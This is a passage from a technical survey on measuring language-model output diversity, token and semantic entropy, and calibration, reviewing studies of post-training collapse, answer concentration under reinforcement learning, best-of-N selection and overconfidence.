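Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model with published versions from each training stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, programming and fiction. They measured variety in meaning mainly by the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

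| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The Think version was trained on worked reasoning from only two other models. The Instruct version started from the Think model as it was after supervised fine-tuning, and was then fine-tuned on examples from a wider range of sources. This second round restored a median of 40% of the lost variety, so supervised fine-tuning can broaden a model's answers as well as narrow them. The RL-Zero versions were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model and kept nearly all of their variety.

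Turning off Think's written reasoning didn't restore the variety of its outputs, although it greatly reduced accuracy on some tasks. The narrowing therefore seems to come from what the model learned, not just from reasoning before answering.

Diversity of meaning and diversity of wording often changed in opposite directions. On creative writing prompts, the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in Think, while a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that aligned models express the same content in varied words.

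That reading is plausible, but repetition within a single text can also lower the count of distinct sequences. They sampled at temperature 0.6, below the 1.0 recommended for the base model, and base models often repeat themselves at low temperatures. Part of the rise from 0.23 to 0.80 may therefore reflect less repetition within each story. The comparison also separates meaning only from wording, and not from token entropy.

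Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When the researchers excluded incorrect answers, 83% of the fall in variety remained on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, but only 38% remained on the programming test MBPP. In fiction, where no answer is simply wrong, the aligned models' stories were less varied, but an AI judge preferred them to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

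### Reinforcement learning with fewer final answers

Token entropy and the variety of answers can also move in opposite directions. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They sampled 32 responses to each mathematics question, then calculated the mean token entropy and the entropy of the final answers.

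| | ProRL 1.5B | DAPO 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy (nats) | 0.44 → 0.52 | 0.18 → 0.29 |
| Entropy of final answers (nats) | 1.30 → 0.66 | 1.61 → 0.61 |
| Effective number of final answers | 3.7 → 1.9 | 5.0 → 1.8 |
| Accuracy | 54.5% → 65.4% | 43.0% → 61.3% |

ProRL has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. Its concentration score fell slightly, from 0.963 to 0.956, while the effective number of final answers almost halved. Judged by the score alone, the model would seem to have become a little more varied.

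This did not hold for three other models that Wu and colleagues tested, in which token entropy and answer entropy both fell. Even among those three, one pair ranked differently on the two measures. Skywork-OR1-7B had lower token entropy than AceReason-7B (0.16 against 0.23 nats) but slightly higher answer entropy (0.54 against 0.50).

When a question has one right answer, training is meant to concentrate the model's outputs on it, but training can also concentrate them on a wrong answer. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 responses per question from two small Qwen models and found that reinforcement learning lowered answer entropy at every level of difficulty, including on questions the base model almost never solved. On those questions, the trained model's outputs often concentrated on an incorrect answer.

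Wu and colleagues found a related drawback when they allowed thousands of attempts per question. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. With so many attempts, a single correct answer can be a lucky guess, so these counts are better evidence of which answers remain possible than of how well either model reasons.

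The experiments by Yu and colleagues come closest to measuring the variety of jokes in the joke example. They classified correct solutions by strategy and compared the effective number of strategies before and after training. With GTPO, one of their six methods, token entropy fell close to zero early in training, which means the wording was almost fixed at each step. Even so, the effective number of strategies stayed at 84% of its original value in the 3B model and 86% in the 7B model.

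Those were also the lowest percentages of any method, so the very low token entropy was still a useful warning. After GTPO, the 3B model solved 85.6% of problems at least once in 64 attempts, down from 92.8% before training. Less extreme entropies were harder to interpret. Clip-Cov left the 3B model with one of the lowest token entropies but 96.0% of its strategies, while KL-Cov preserved more entropy but fewer strategies (94.8%). Yu and colleagues ran each method only once per model size, so a difference of about one percentage point could easily be due to chance.

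### Variety across prompts

Even a model that is nearly certain of every token can produce varied text across prompts, because different contexts lead to different tokens. Srivastava expresses this with collision probability, the chance that two samples match. If we average the next-token distributions from many contexts, the collision probability of the average is

C(average) = C(within) − D

where C(within) is the mean collision probability of the separate distributions. D is the variance of each token's probability across contexts, added up over all tokens.

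For example, suppose a model is certain of "the" in one context and certain of "of" in another. Each distribution has a collision probability of 1. Each token has a probability of 1 in one context and 0 in the other, which gives a variance of 0.25, so D is 0.5. The average distribution gives each token a probability of 0.5, and its collision probability is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Both next-token distributions have zero entropy, but a token picked from a random context is equally likely to be either word.

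Srivastava tested this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 200 passages from four books. At temperature 0.1, C(within) was 0.90 and D was 0.88. The separate distributions implied a collision entropy of 0.14 bits (0.10 nats), or about 1.1 effective choices per context. Across all contexts together, it was 5.65 bits (3.92 nats), or about 50 effective choices. The variety came from the passages, so the result doesn't imply that the model would give varied answers to any one prompt.

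Different measures can also give conflicting results for the same text. After the nine rounds of self-training at temperature 1 described earlier, a 13,000-word sample of GPT-2's text contained 24% fewer different words than a sample from before the training. But its collision entropy was 0.91 bits (0.63 nats) higher, so two randomly chosen words were 47% less likely to match. The model had stopped using many rare words, but it also used the most common words, mostly function words such as "the", less often.

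Whether each measure rose or fell over nine rounds depended on the temperature at which the model generated its training text. The table shows the approximate temperature above which each measure rose instead of falling.

| Measure of the generated text | Temperature at which a loss became a gain |
|---|---|
| Min-entropy (depends only on the commonest word) | 0.93 |
| Collision entropy | 0.96 |
| Shannon entropy | 1.00 |
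| Number of different words | 1.04 |

All four measures fell at low temperatures and rose at moderately high ones. At temperatures between 0.93 and 1.04, whether the text became more varied depends on the measure used. Srivastava found that training on human-written text could produce the same split between measures while the model's predictions of other human-written text improved, so a split isn't proof of damage.

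Pooling text from different prompts can also hide a collapse within one of them. In *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, Smith asked five Claude models for random male or female names. The 37,500 valid responses contained 1,680 different names and had an entropy of 7.1 bits (4.9 nats), equivalent to about 137 equally likely names. But when Smith gave Claude Opus 4.5 the simplest request for a male name, it answered "Marcus" all 100 times. After 100 identical answers, the combined probability of all other names is unlikely to be above about 3%, though it may not be zero.

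Asking for more variety could make the problem worse. When some of Smith's prompts asked the models to imagine a uniform distribution over names from every culture and period, the entropy of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers fell from 3.9 to 3.1 bits (2.7 to 2.1 nats). One version of the prompt produced "Amara" 105 times out of 105. Adding a few random, unrelated words to the prompts gave the model a different context each time, which generally increased the variety, as D in Srivastava's formula would suggest.

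### Measurements to pair with the score

The most useful measure to report alongside a concentration score is an estimate of how many kinds of answer the model gives to one prompt. Estimating this requires sampling repeatedly and grouping the answers by meaning. Suppose ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one. Their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the entropy over groups, often called semantic entropy, is 0.898 nats and the effective number of answers is 2.5. Of the 45 possible pairs of answers, 18 are in the same group, so the collision probability is 0.4.

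A small sample, such as ten outputs, can reveal a severe collapse but cannot show how varied a broad distribution is. Comparisons between models should use the same number of samples, temperature, truncation and maximum length.

Grouping the answers requires as much care as calculating the entropy. Numerical answers are easy to group because identical results go together, as in the study by Wu and colleagues. Longer answers require embeddings, a model that judges whether two answers imply each other, or a classification of strategies. Yu and colleagues had people check their classification. Anyone who uses a similarity threshold should report it, try several values, and read some of the answers that were grouped together.

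*DyJR* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for database queries, avoids this difficulty in a controlled test. Its training examples used five approaches, each with its own opening phrase, such as "Divide and Conquer", so the researchers could count how many approaches appeared in 32 responses without judging what the responses meant. This works only if the people who build the training data can label the approaches in advance, and a model might learn an opening phrase without following the approach it names.

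Measures of wording are a useful addition to semantic entropy but a poor replacement for it. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) compared semantic entropy with several of these measures on three sets of tasks and found that the correlations varied by task. The paper attributes this to the difference between varied ideas and varied phrasing. A low correlation is consistent with that explanation, but grouping outputs incorrectly by meaning would also produce one, so the groups still need to be checked against human judgement.

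The choice of measurements depends on what may have narrowed:

| What may have narrowed | What to report |
|---|---|
| The next token | Mean token entropy in nats before truncation, with the length of the text |
| Kinds of answer to one prompt | Effective number of groups and share of matching pairs |
| Correct answers | The same two figures with wrong answers removed, plus accuracy |
| Wording | Share of distinct word sequences in texts of equal length |
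| Text across prompts | Number of different words and collision entropy in a sample of fixed size |

Ten samples from each of the two joke-telling models would be enough to correct the ranking. Model A's answers would always form one group, while model B would tell ten different jokes about 96% of the time.

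## Concentration and overconfidence

A model is overconfident when it is right less often than its probabilities imply. Detecting overconfidence requires the correct answers as well as the probabilities. The concentration score depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same whether or not the model's certainty is justified.

### Equal confidence, unequal accuracy

Suppose two models answer two-choice questions, and both always give one answer a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.05. The first model's higher-probability answer is right 95% of the time, and the second's is right 60% of the time. The table assumes V = 128,256.

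| | Calibrated model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the preferred answer | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.199 | 0.199 |
| Concentration score | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 60% |
| Average surprisal of the right answer (nats) | 0.199 | 1.229 |

The models differ only in the last two rows, which depend on the right answers.

A lower score doesn't rule out overconfidence. A model that assigns its answers a probability of 0.7 but is right half the time scores 0.948 and is overconfident, while one that assigns 0.99 and is right 99% of the time scores 0.995 and is calibrated.

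### Certainty about words and certainty about claims

The probabilities in the table are for whole answers, but a concentration score describes one token at a time. In the sentence "I'm not sure, but it may have been 1968", for example, a model could give a probability near 1 to "sure" after "I'm not" and to "but" after the comma. The sentence would then have a high average score even though it expresses doubt.

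Scores also depend on the kind of token. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that punctuation, mathematical symbols and digits had higher average certainty than word-like tokens in answers from each of five reasoning models. An answer with many formulas may therefore score higher than one in prose, whether or not it is right.

In a long answer, the tokens that state the claim hardly affect the average token entropy. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The answers averaged 602 tokens, only one of which was the chosen letter. Mean token entropy was 0.2232 nats with that token and 0.2237 without it. Entropy at the letter averaged 0.0536 nats.

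Measuring only the answer token doesn't solve the problem, because by then the model usually puts nearly all the probability on one letter. Bahuguna sampled 64 answers per question and found that even in those that disagreed with the most common answer, the chosen letter typically led the next-best letter by at least 20.4 nats, or odds of about 780 million to one. The same model can therefore assign almost all the probability to A in one response and to B in another response to the same question. Bahuguna infers, but did not measure, that the uncertainty is more likely to be in which line of reasoning the model writes.

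### Entropy calibration

For the calibrated model in the first table, the entropy equals the average surprisal of the right answer. Cao and colleagues apply the same test to whole texts, using a definition from 2020. They compare a model's entropy on text it generates with its log loss, which is its average surprisal on text written by people:

calibration error = entropy on the model's own text − log loss on human text

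A positive error means that the model's text is too random, and a negative error means that it is too predictable.

This is a weaker test than checking each prediction. It compares two averages, so overconfidence in some contexts can cancel underconfidence in others. A model that ignored context and gave every token its overall frequency in human text would have an error of zero. The test also uses human text as its standard rather than truth, so a model that repeats a popular misconception as often as people do would pass.

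Base models had positive errors because their entropy rose during generation. Larger models did only slightly better. In the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the error scaled as model size to the power of about −0.13 on Wikipedia passages and stories, and about −0.35 on code, so a model ten times as large would have an error about 26% smaller on text and 55% smaller on code. In the older families, Llama 2 and Pythia, size made almost no difference on text.

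Cao and colleagues explain the slow improvement with a simple model of rare tokens. Suppose the nth most common item in the training data has a frequency proportional to 1/n^α. After training on m items, the chance of generating one that appeared only once is roughly proportional to

m^(1/α − 1)

If α is 1, the exponent is 0 and more data doesn't help. If α is 1.5, the exponent is −0.33. The measured values of α were about 0.9 for Wikipedia, 1.1 for stories and 1.5 for code, so the model correctly predicts faster improvement on code. This is some evidence for the model, but three datasets are too few to confirm it.

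The researchers also tried to reduce the error by lowering the temperature to between 0.95 and 0.8 and by instruction tuning the models. Both methods generally reduced entropy but increased log loss, so the models' predictions became more concentrated but matched human text less well. The temperature that brought the error to zero was similar for models of different sizes. Instruction tuning had a larger effect on larger models, and the largest had entropy below their log loss after tuning.

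That pattern did not hold in every family. Instruction tuning seemed to increase the error in Llama 3, and the researchers suspect that a misconfigured tokeniser was the cause. A negative error also has more than one possible cause. Instruction tuning teaches a model to write in a particular style, which could raise its log loss on Wikipedia passages and stories without making its factual answers less reliable.

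Reducing entropy need not always increase log loss. Cao and colleagues prove that, in principle, a model can be calibrated without this cost by adjusting each candidate token according to what would follow it. The adjusted probability is proportional to the exponential of

(1 + a) × log p − a × (expected entropy of the rest of the text)

where p is the token's original probability and a sets the strength of the adjustment. With a positive a, tokens that tend to derail the text become less likely. The proof assumes that another model can predict the future entropy accurately. The procedure would need a separate predictor for every position and candidate token, so it isn't practical.

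### Coins, dice and cards

Overconfidence is easier to identify when the right distribution is known. Toney-Wails and Wails gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek ten prompts about chance events and random choices, such as "Roll a six-sided die", and asked for only the result. A second version of each prompt added wording such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". They collected five responses to each version and averaged the entropy and the chosen token's probability.

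The table shows some of the results for the second version, with entropies converted from bits to nats. Each cell gives the probability followed by the entropy.

| Prompt | Fair distribution | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.5; 0.69 | 0.999; 0.01 | 0.998; 0.01 |
| Six-sided die | 0.167; 1.79 | 0.924; 0.31 | 0.593; 0.80 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0.333; 1.10 | 0.5; 0.46 | 0.978; 0.10 |
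| Playing card | 0.019; 3.95 | 0.13; 2.42 | 0.994; 0.04 |
| Shakespeare play | 0.026; 3.66 | 0.20; 2.07 | 0.4; 0.76 |

Every response was a valid outcome, but the distributions were far too concentrated. Both models answered "heads" and "4" every time. The explicit wording often helped GPT-4.1, whose average probability for its chosen Shakespeare play fell from 0.66 to 0.20. But the same wording made DeepSeek's choice of card more predictable. The probability rose from 0.6 to 0.994, and the model picked the seven of hearts in all five responses.

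The die example shows that a model's log loss can be much higher than its entropy. GPT-4.1 gave "4" a probability of 0.924, which leaves at most 0.076 for the other five numbers. Its entropy was 0.31 nats, but its expected log loss on rolls of a fair die would be at least 3.5 nats. A model that gave each number the same probability would have 1.79 nats for both.

This test is most reliable for single-token answers. A card or a play usually takes several tokens, so the probability of one token is not the probability of the whole answer. DeepSeek's figures for the die are also hard to reconcile with its responses. If "4" had average probabilities of about 0.3 and 0.593 in the two versions, the chance of getting it all ten times would be less than one in a thousand. The responses may not have been sampled from the reported probabilities.

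Both models could explain the correct probabilities when Toney-Wails and Wails asked about these scenarios in conversation. Choosing "4" with near-certainty is therefore not evidence that a model believes the die is loaded.

A model can match the entropy of the true distribution exactly and still have the wrong distribution. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a model that assigns tails a probability of 0.9 has the correct entropy but favours the wrong side.

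### Separating right answers from wrong ones

A poorly calibrated confidence score could still be useful if it tends to be higher for right answers. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It estimates the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one (*SENECA*, 2026). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

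AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing entropy by log V doesn't change it. For the same reason, AUROC cannot detect overconfidence. If a model gave all its right answers a confidence of 0.99 and all its wrong answers 0.98, its AUROC would be 1, even if most of its answers were wrong.

Mean token entropy usually does only slightly better than guessing. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), it had an AUROC of 0.581 on one set of short answers from Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 0.618 for the probability of the whole answer. The result for Qwen3-14B on TruthfulQA, mentioned earlier, was similar at 0.603.

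A score can also have a high AUROC without helping anyone choose between responses to the same question. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two questions and ten responses to each. For the first question, nine responses are right and all ten have a score of 1. For the second, one response is right and all ten have a score of 0. The AUROC across all 20 responses is 0.9.

They therefore tested the two abilities separately, using mathematics competition questions and GPQA Diamond. They calculated four scores from the 20 most probable tokens at each position and averaged each score over the response. The table's middle column is the AUROC among responses to the same question. The last column is the chance that, of two questions, the one the model answers correctly more often has the higher average score.

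| Certainty score | Right against wrong, same question | Ranking of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap between the 1st and 20th tokens | 0.615 | 0.740 |
| Self-certainty | 0.615 | 0.733 |
| Negative entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 |
| Log of the highest probability | 0.528 | 0.659 |

Entropy identified easy questions better than it identified right answers. Its AUROC within questions varied by model, from 0.482 (slightly worse than guessing) for Gemma 4-26B to 0.666 for the smaller Gemma 4-E4B.

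Part of the advantage in ranking questions came from questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. When Zhou and colleagues excluded these, the logit gap's figure fell from 0.740 to 0.666. Combining all the responses gave the logit gap an AUROC of 0.799, but 99% of the pairs compared came from different questions. An AUROC calculated this way mainly measures how well a score tracks question difficulty.

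Bahuguna found the same distinction at the answer token. Across all questions, the chosen letter led by more than 10 nats in 82.0% of right answers and 76.2% of wrong ones. Among answers to the same question, the difference between right and wrong answers was −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −5.0 to 2.2).

### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-N selection samples N answers to a question and keeps the one with the best score. This requires telling right answers from wrong ones to the same question, the task at which entropy is weakest. Kang and colleagues compared self-certainty, negative entropy, the effective number of choices, perplexity and a Gini impurity score that equals the collision probability. They used each score to select from 64 answers per question, generated by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on LiveBench-Math.

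Self-certainty was the only score that kept improving as N rose to 32 and 64. The others levelled off or got worse after N = 16 and, unlike self-certainty, tended to favour longer answers. Perplexity often favoured responses that never reached an answer, including repetitive ones, because repetition is easy to predict.

Even so, self-certainty did worse than majority voting, which ignores the probabilities and picks the most common final answer. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. In the weighted vote, the answer ranked r by self-certainty gets (N − r + 1)^1.2 votes.

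| Benchmark | N | First answer | Highest self-certainty | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 32 | 17.66 | 22.01 | 26.25 | 26.69 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 64 | 82.08 | 88.90 | 90.99 | 90.95 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 64 | 49.09 | 56.70 | 63.40 | 64.10 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting code output) | 64 | 42.93 | 45.83 | 50.42 | 50.85 |

Self-certainty contains some information about correctness, since using it to select an answer is more accurate than taking the first one. But weighting votes by self-certainty improves accuracy by less than one percentage point over a plain majority vote.

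The same study also found that relying on the score alone can reduce accuracy. On MATH, the researchers averaged the self-certainty of all responses with the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest average. Accuracy fell from 46.92% with 8 samples to 32.94% with 64, well below the accuracy of taking the first answer. This is probably because more samples produce more rare wrong answers, and an answer that appears only once can easily have an unusually high average.

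Self-certainty is more useful when voting is impossible, as with programs, where every sample may be different. On a code-generation benchmark, it did better than greedy decoding with both models tested.

Later experiments also give mixed results. In *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) tested self-certainty with eight samples from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. It did slightly better than majority voting at temperature 1 on GSM8K (32.22% against 31.61%) but worse on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning (14.68% against 16.24%). Lowering the temperature to 0.6 helped far more, raising majority voting to 41.32% on GSM8K and 17.84% on MMLU-Pro.

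Choosing individual reasoning steps by self-certainty seems to work better than choosing whole answers, at least in small models. In *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, choosing steps this way matched or beat majority voting in many tests of models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. But on 100 competition problems, choosing only the first few steps this way gave the best accuracy, and choosing every step this way reduced it. Always picking the most certain continuation can apparently lead a model into poor reasoning.

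Zhou and colleagues used certainty over the first 1,000 tokens to decide how many responses to sample for each question, and certainty over the last 500 to weight each response's vote. This reached 79.54% accuracy, compared with 78.71% for a majority vote over 256 responses, and used 82% fewer tokens. The main benefit was the saving in tokens, which fits the finding that certainty is a better guide to difficulty than to correctness.

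### Entropy over meanings

Semantic entropy is the entropy over groups of sampled answers with the same meaning, so it measures uncertainty about the answer instead of the next word. Each group's weight can be its share of the answers, as in the earlier example, or can be calculated from the probabilities the model gave those answers.

Suppose a model is asked "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" ten times and answers "1989" four times, "In 1989" three times and "It fell in 1989" three times. The entropy over the different strings is 1.09 nats, but all ten answers mean the same thing, so the semantic entropy is 0. If the answers were "1987" four times, "1989" three times and "1991" three times, both entropies would be 1.09 nats, so only semantic entropy distinguishes the two cases.

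Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. Toney-Wails and Wails report that it outperformed the baselines in tests on two question-answering datasets. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares 16 methods and reports AUROCs for semantic entropy of 0.807 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.804 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.767 for Qwen-2.5-14B. These are well above the figures given earlier for mean token entropy, although the tests used different questions and models.

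The AUROC fell to 0.785, 0.707 and 0.708 when the questions involved two further sources of uncertainty. This is an inherent difficulty for methods based on variety, because answers can vary when a question is ambiguous or has several good answers, as well as when the model lacks knowledge.

Results also depend heavily on the model and dataset. For Llama-3.2-1B, *The Origins of Stochasticity* reports an AUROC of 0.769 on one benchmark but only 0.540 on another, where the model got nearly everything wrong. On the first benchmark, the confidence derived from semantic entropy differed from actual accuracy by an average of 45 percentage points, so the measure was useful for ranking answers but not as a probability of being right.

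Semantic entropy has one value for each question, so it can flag a question as risky but can't be used to choose among the sampled answers. It also requires several responses, whereas token entropy needs only one.

### Errors that repeat

As the TruthfulQA test of Qwen3-14B showed, semantic entropy can't detect errors that a model repeats in every answer. Taking more samples doesn't help, because the model's distribution over answers is itself concentrated. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these errors self-consistent, and uses the term only if the greedy answer and 15 random samples all have the same meaning.

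Such errors can make up a large share of a capable model's mistakes. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, reworded without changing their meaning. The models were right about nine times in ten. A filter that kept only questions with consistent answers passed 90% of the data, but also 60% of the errors. In 77.7% of those errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question.

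If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the filter would therefore pass 900 answers, including 60 errors, about 47 of them identical across every version. The error rate would be 6.7% among the answers that passed and 40% among those that did not. Inconsistency is thus a useful warning sign, but consistency gives only weak assurance that an answer is correct.

Comparing different models helps less than one might expect. According to Bahuguna's summary of the study, the two models shared consistent errors 3.5 times as often as if their errors were independent.

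Agreement can be even less informative on hard questions. Bahuguna grouped the GPQA Diamond questions, on which guessing would be right 25% of the time, by the share of samples that gave the most common answer. When at least 75% of samples agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B did slightly better, at 30.4%, when fewer than half agreed.

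When a model's most common answer is wrong, majority voting makes the model wrong more often. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a vote over many samples is almost never right. In Bahuguna's experiment, voting over 64 samples reduced Qwen's chance of being right on 56.6% of the questions, even though average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9%.

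### How training affects calibration

Pretraining discourages overconfidence, but training on rewards can encourage it. Suppose a model can't tell the questions in some group apart, and that answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for 40%. Let q be the probability the model gives to A. Pretraining minimises the average surprisal of the right answer,

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.6, where the model is calibrated. Now suppose that training instead gives a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average reward is

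0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest at q = 1. The model would always answer A, with complete certainty, and be right 60% of the time.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) develops a more general theory of calibration over meanings. It predicts that a model trained to minimise surprisal will be calibrated on questions like those in its training data if it can predict, from the question alone, how likely it is to give each kind of answer. This prediction covers pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after training on preferences or rewards, but doesn't rule it out.

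The largest instruction-tuned models in the study by Cao and colleagues had low entropy, which fits this prediction but doesn't test it directly. Instruction-tuned models have often had both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and the study compared entropy with human text, not with right answers. Reinforcement learning often concentrated two small Qwen models' outputs on a wrong answer for questions their base models almost never solved, which is closer to the example above.

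After such training, a model's outputs can therefore become more concentrated and its answers better while its calibration gets worse. In the example, moving q from 0.6 to 1 raises the accuracy of sampled answers from 52% to 60%, while the average probability of the sampled answer rises from 0.52 to 1.

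## Flat distributions and uncommitted answers

A model can give a noncommittal answer without having flat next-token distributions, as the earlier sentence about 1968 showed. It can also take a firm position when many wordings of that position are about equally likely.

### A predictable hedge and an unpredictable recommendation

Suppose someone asks two models whether to choose a fixed or a variable mortgage rate. One answers "It depends on your situation" and the other answers "Definitely choose the fixed rate." The probabilities below are illustrative, and unlisted tokens have probability zero.

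| Hedge: candidates | Entropy (nats) | Recommendation: candidates | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It 0.96, That 0.04 | 0.168 | Definitely, Absolutely, Certainly, Simply 0.25 each | 1.386 |
| depends 0.99, really 0.01 | 0.056 | choose, take, pick, get, select 0.2 each | 1.609 |
| on 1 | 0 | the 0.9, a 0.1 | 0.325 |
| your 0.97, several 0.03 | 0.135 | fixed 1 | 0 |
| situation 0.95, circumstances 0.05 | 0.199 | rate 0.5, option 0.5 | 0.693 |
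| full stop 0.99, comma 0.01 | 0.056 | full stop 1 | 0 |
| **Mean** | **0.102** | **Mean** | **0.669** |

With V = 128,256, the concentration score is 0.991 for the hedge and 0.943 for the recommendation. The second model's uncertainty is only about wording, since every alternative in its column still recommends the fixed rate.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, distinguish a model's intrinsic uncertainty from its linguistic uncertainty. Intrinsic uncertainty is high if the model would probably give a conflicting answer when asked again, while linguistic uncertainty is the doubt its wording expresses. They argue that the two should match and conclude that current models are far from this.

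A model's wording can express more or less confidence than the consistency of its answers suggests. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3.1 repeatedly answered a two-choice question about how to bring on a sneeze. Its answers agreed on the correct choice, looking into sunlight, but included hedges such as "not completely confident".

Unhedged guesses are common too. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but hedging only weakly predicted whether an answer was wrong (AUROC 0.56). Some questions left out what they referred to, so a model had to guess it to answer. Of the 471 answers to these questions, 52.0% were wrong, and only 27 stated an assumption or pointed out the missing context.

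### Causes of high entropy at one position

A high entropy at a single position can have at least six causes. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Cause | Text so far | Leading candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Many good continuations | "Once upon a time there was a" | king, girl, fox |
| Interchangeable wordings | "The house has a very" | big, large |
| Several right answers | "The most common rock in Earth's crust is" | granite, basalt |
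| Missing knowledge | "The village's first mayor was born in" | 1871, 1874, 1880 |
| Unfamiliar input | A string of random characters | Unrelated characters and word fragments |
| Text that has already gone wrong | A story that has turned into scraps of code | Symbols, names, word fragments |

*The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) notes that several next words can remain valid even when the surrounding text is informative, which makes some entropy a normal property of language.

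According to *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025), a model's output distribution tends to be more uniform when the model lacks the knowledge to answer a difficult question. But entropy can also be low in these cases, because models sometimes repeat the same wrong answer.

The last two causes, seen earlier in the random-token experiment and the derailed texts, have more to do with the preceding text than with the question. Reading the text before the high-entropy position should reveal either one.

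Several causes can contribute at once. A model that hasn't learned the mayor's year of birth might also split probability between "in" and "around", and the entropies of the two choices add together.

### Uncertainty in the world and uncertainty from ignorance

Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from variability in the thing being predicted, and epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, for which no further information would justify a prediction other than 50% heads. More information can reduce epistemic uncertainty, such as uncertainty about a mayor's year of birth.

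A single probability distribution cannot separate randomness in the outcome from lack of knowledge about it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) explains that someone who knows a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it may both assign 50% to heads. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) point out in *Experts Don't Cheat* that calibration doesn't separate them either. A model that cannot distinguish coins biased towards heads from coins equally biased towards tails is calibrated if it predicts 50% for all of them.

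Their solution is to train a model to predict pairs of independent answers to the same question, and then check whether seeing one answer changes its prediction of the other. Suppose a coin is fair and the model knows it. Its probability of heads is 0.5 both before and after it sees one toss land heads. Now suppose the coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the model considers both equally likely. Its probability of heads also starts at 0.5, but rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 after one toss lands heads.

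For a model that is calibrated on pairs, the variance of the true probability, given what the model knows, is

p(y) × (p(y again after seeing y) − p(y))

This is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 for the fair coin and 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16 for the biased one. The square root of 0.16 is 0.4, the distance between the model's 0.5 and the true value of 0.9 or 0.1. The entropy of the first prediction is 0.693 nats in both cases.

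The method needs at least two independent answers to each training question, which ordinary text rarely contains. Johnson and colleagues tested it on ambiguous images, an artificial language and a navigation task, so its value for large chat models is still uncertain.

A similar test works without training on pairs. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) trained a small model on artificial questions, some with a fixed answer and others with a random one. In one example of each kind, the model at first gave the two possible answers about equal probability. Adding an answer to the prompt distinguished the two kinds of question, because copying that answer helps only when the correct answer is fixed.

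Ambiguous questions don't fit neatly into the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Researchers usually class the uncertainty these questions create as aleatoric, because the model may know every relevant fact and still have several valid answers. But the person asking could remove it by adding a few words, so whether it is reducible depends on whether the question can change.

Ambiguity also weakens error detectors other than semantic entropy. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) found that existing methods performed well on unambiguous questions but close to chance on ambiguous ones.

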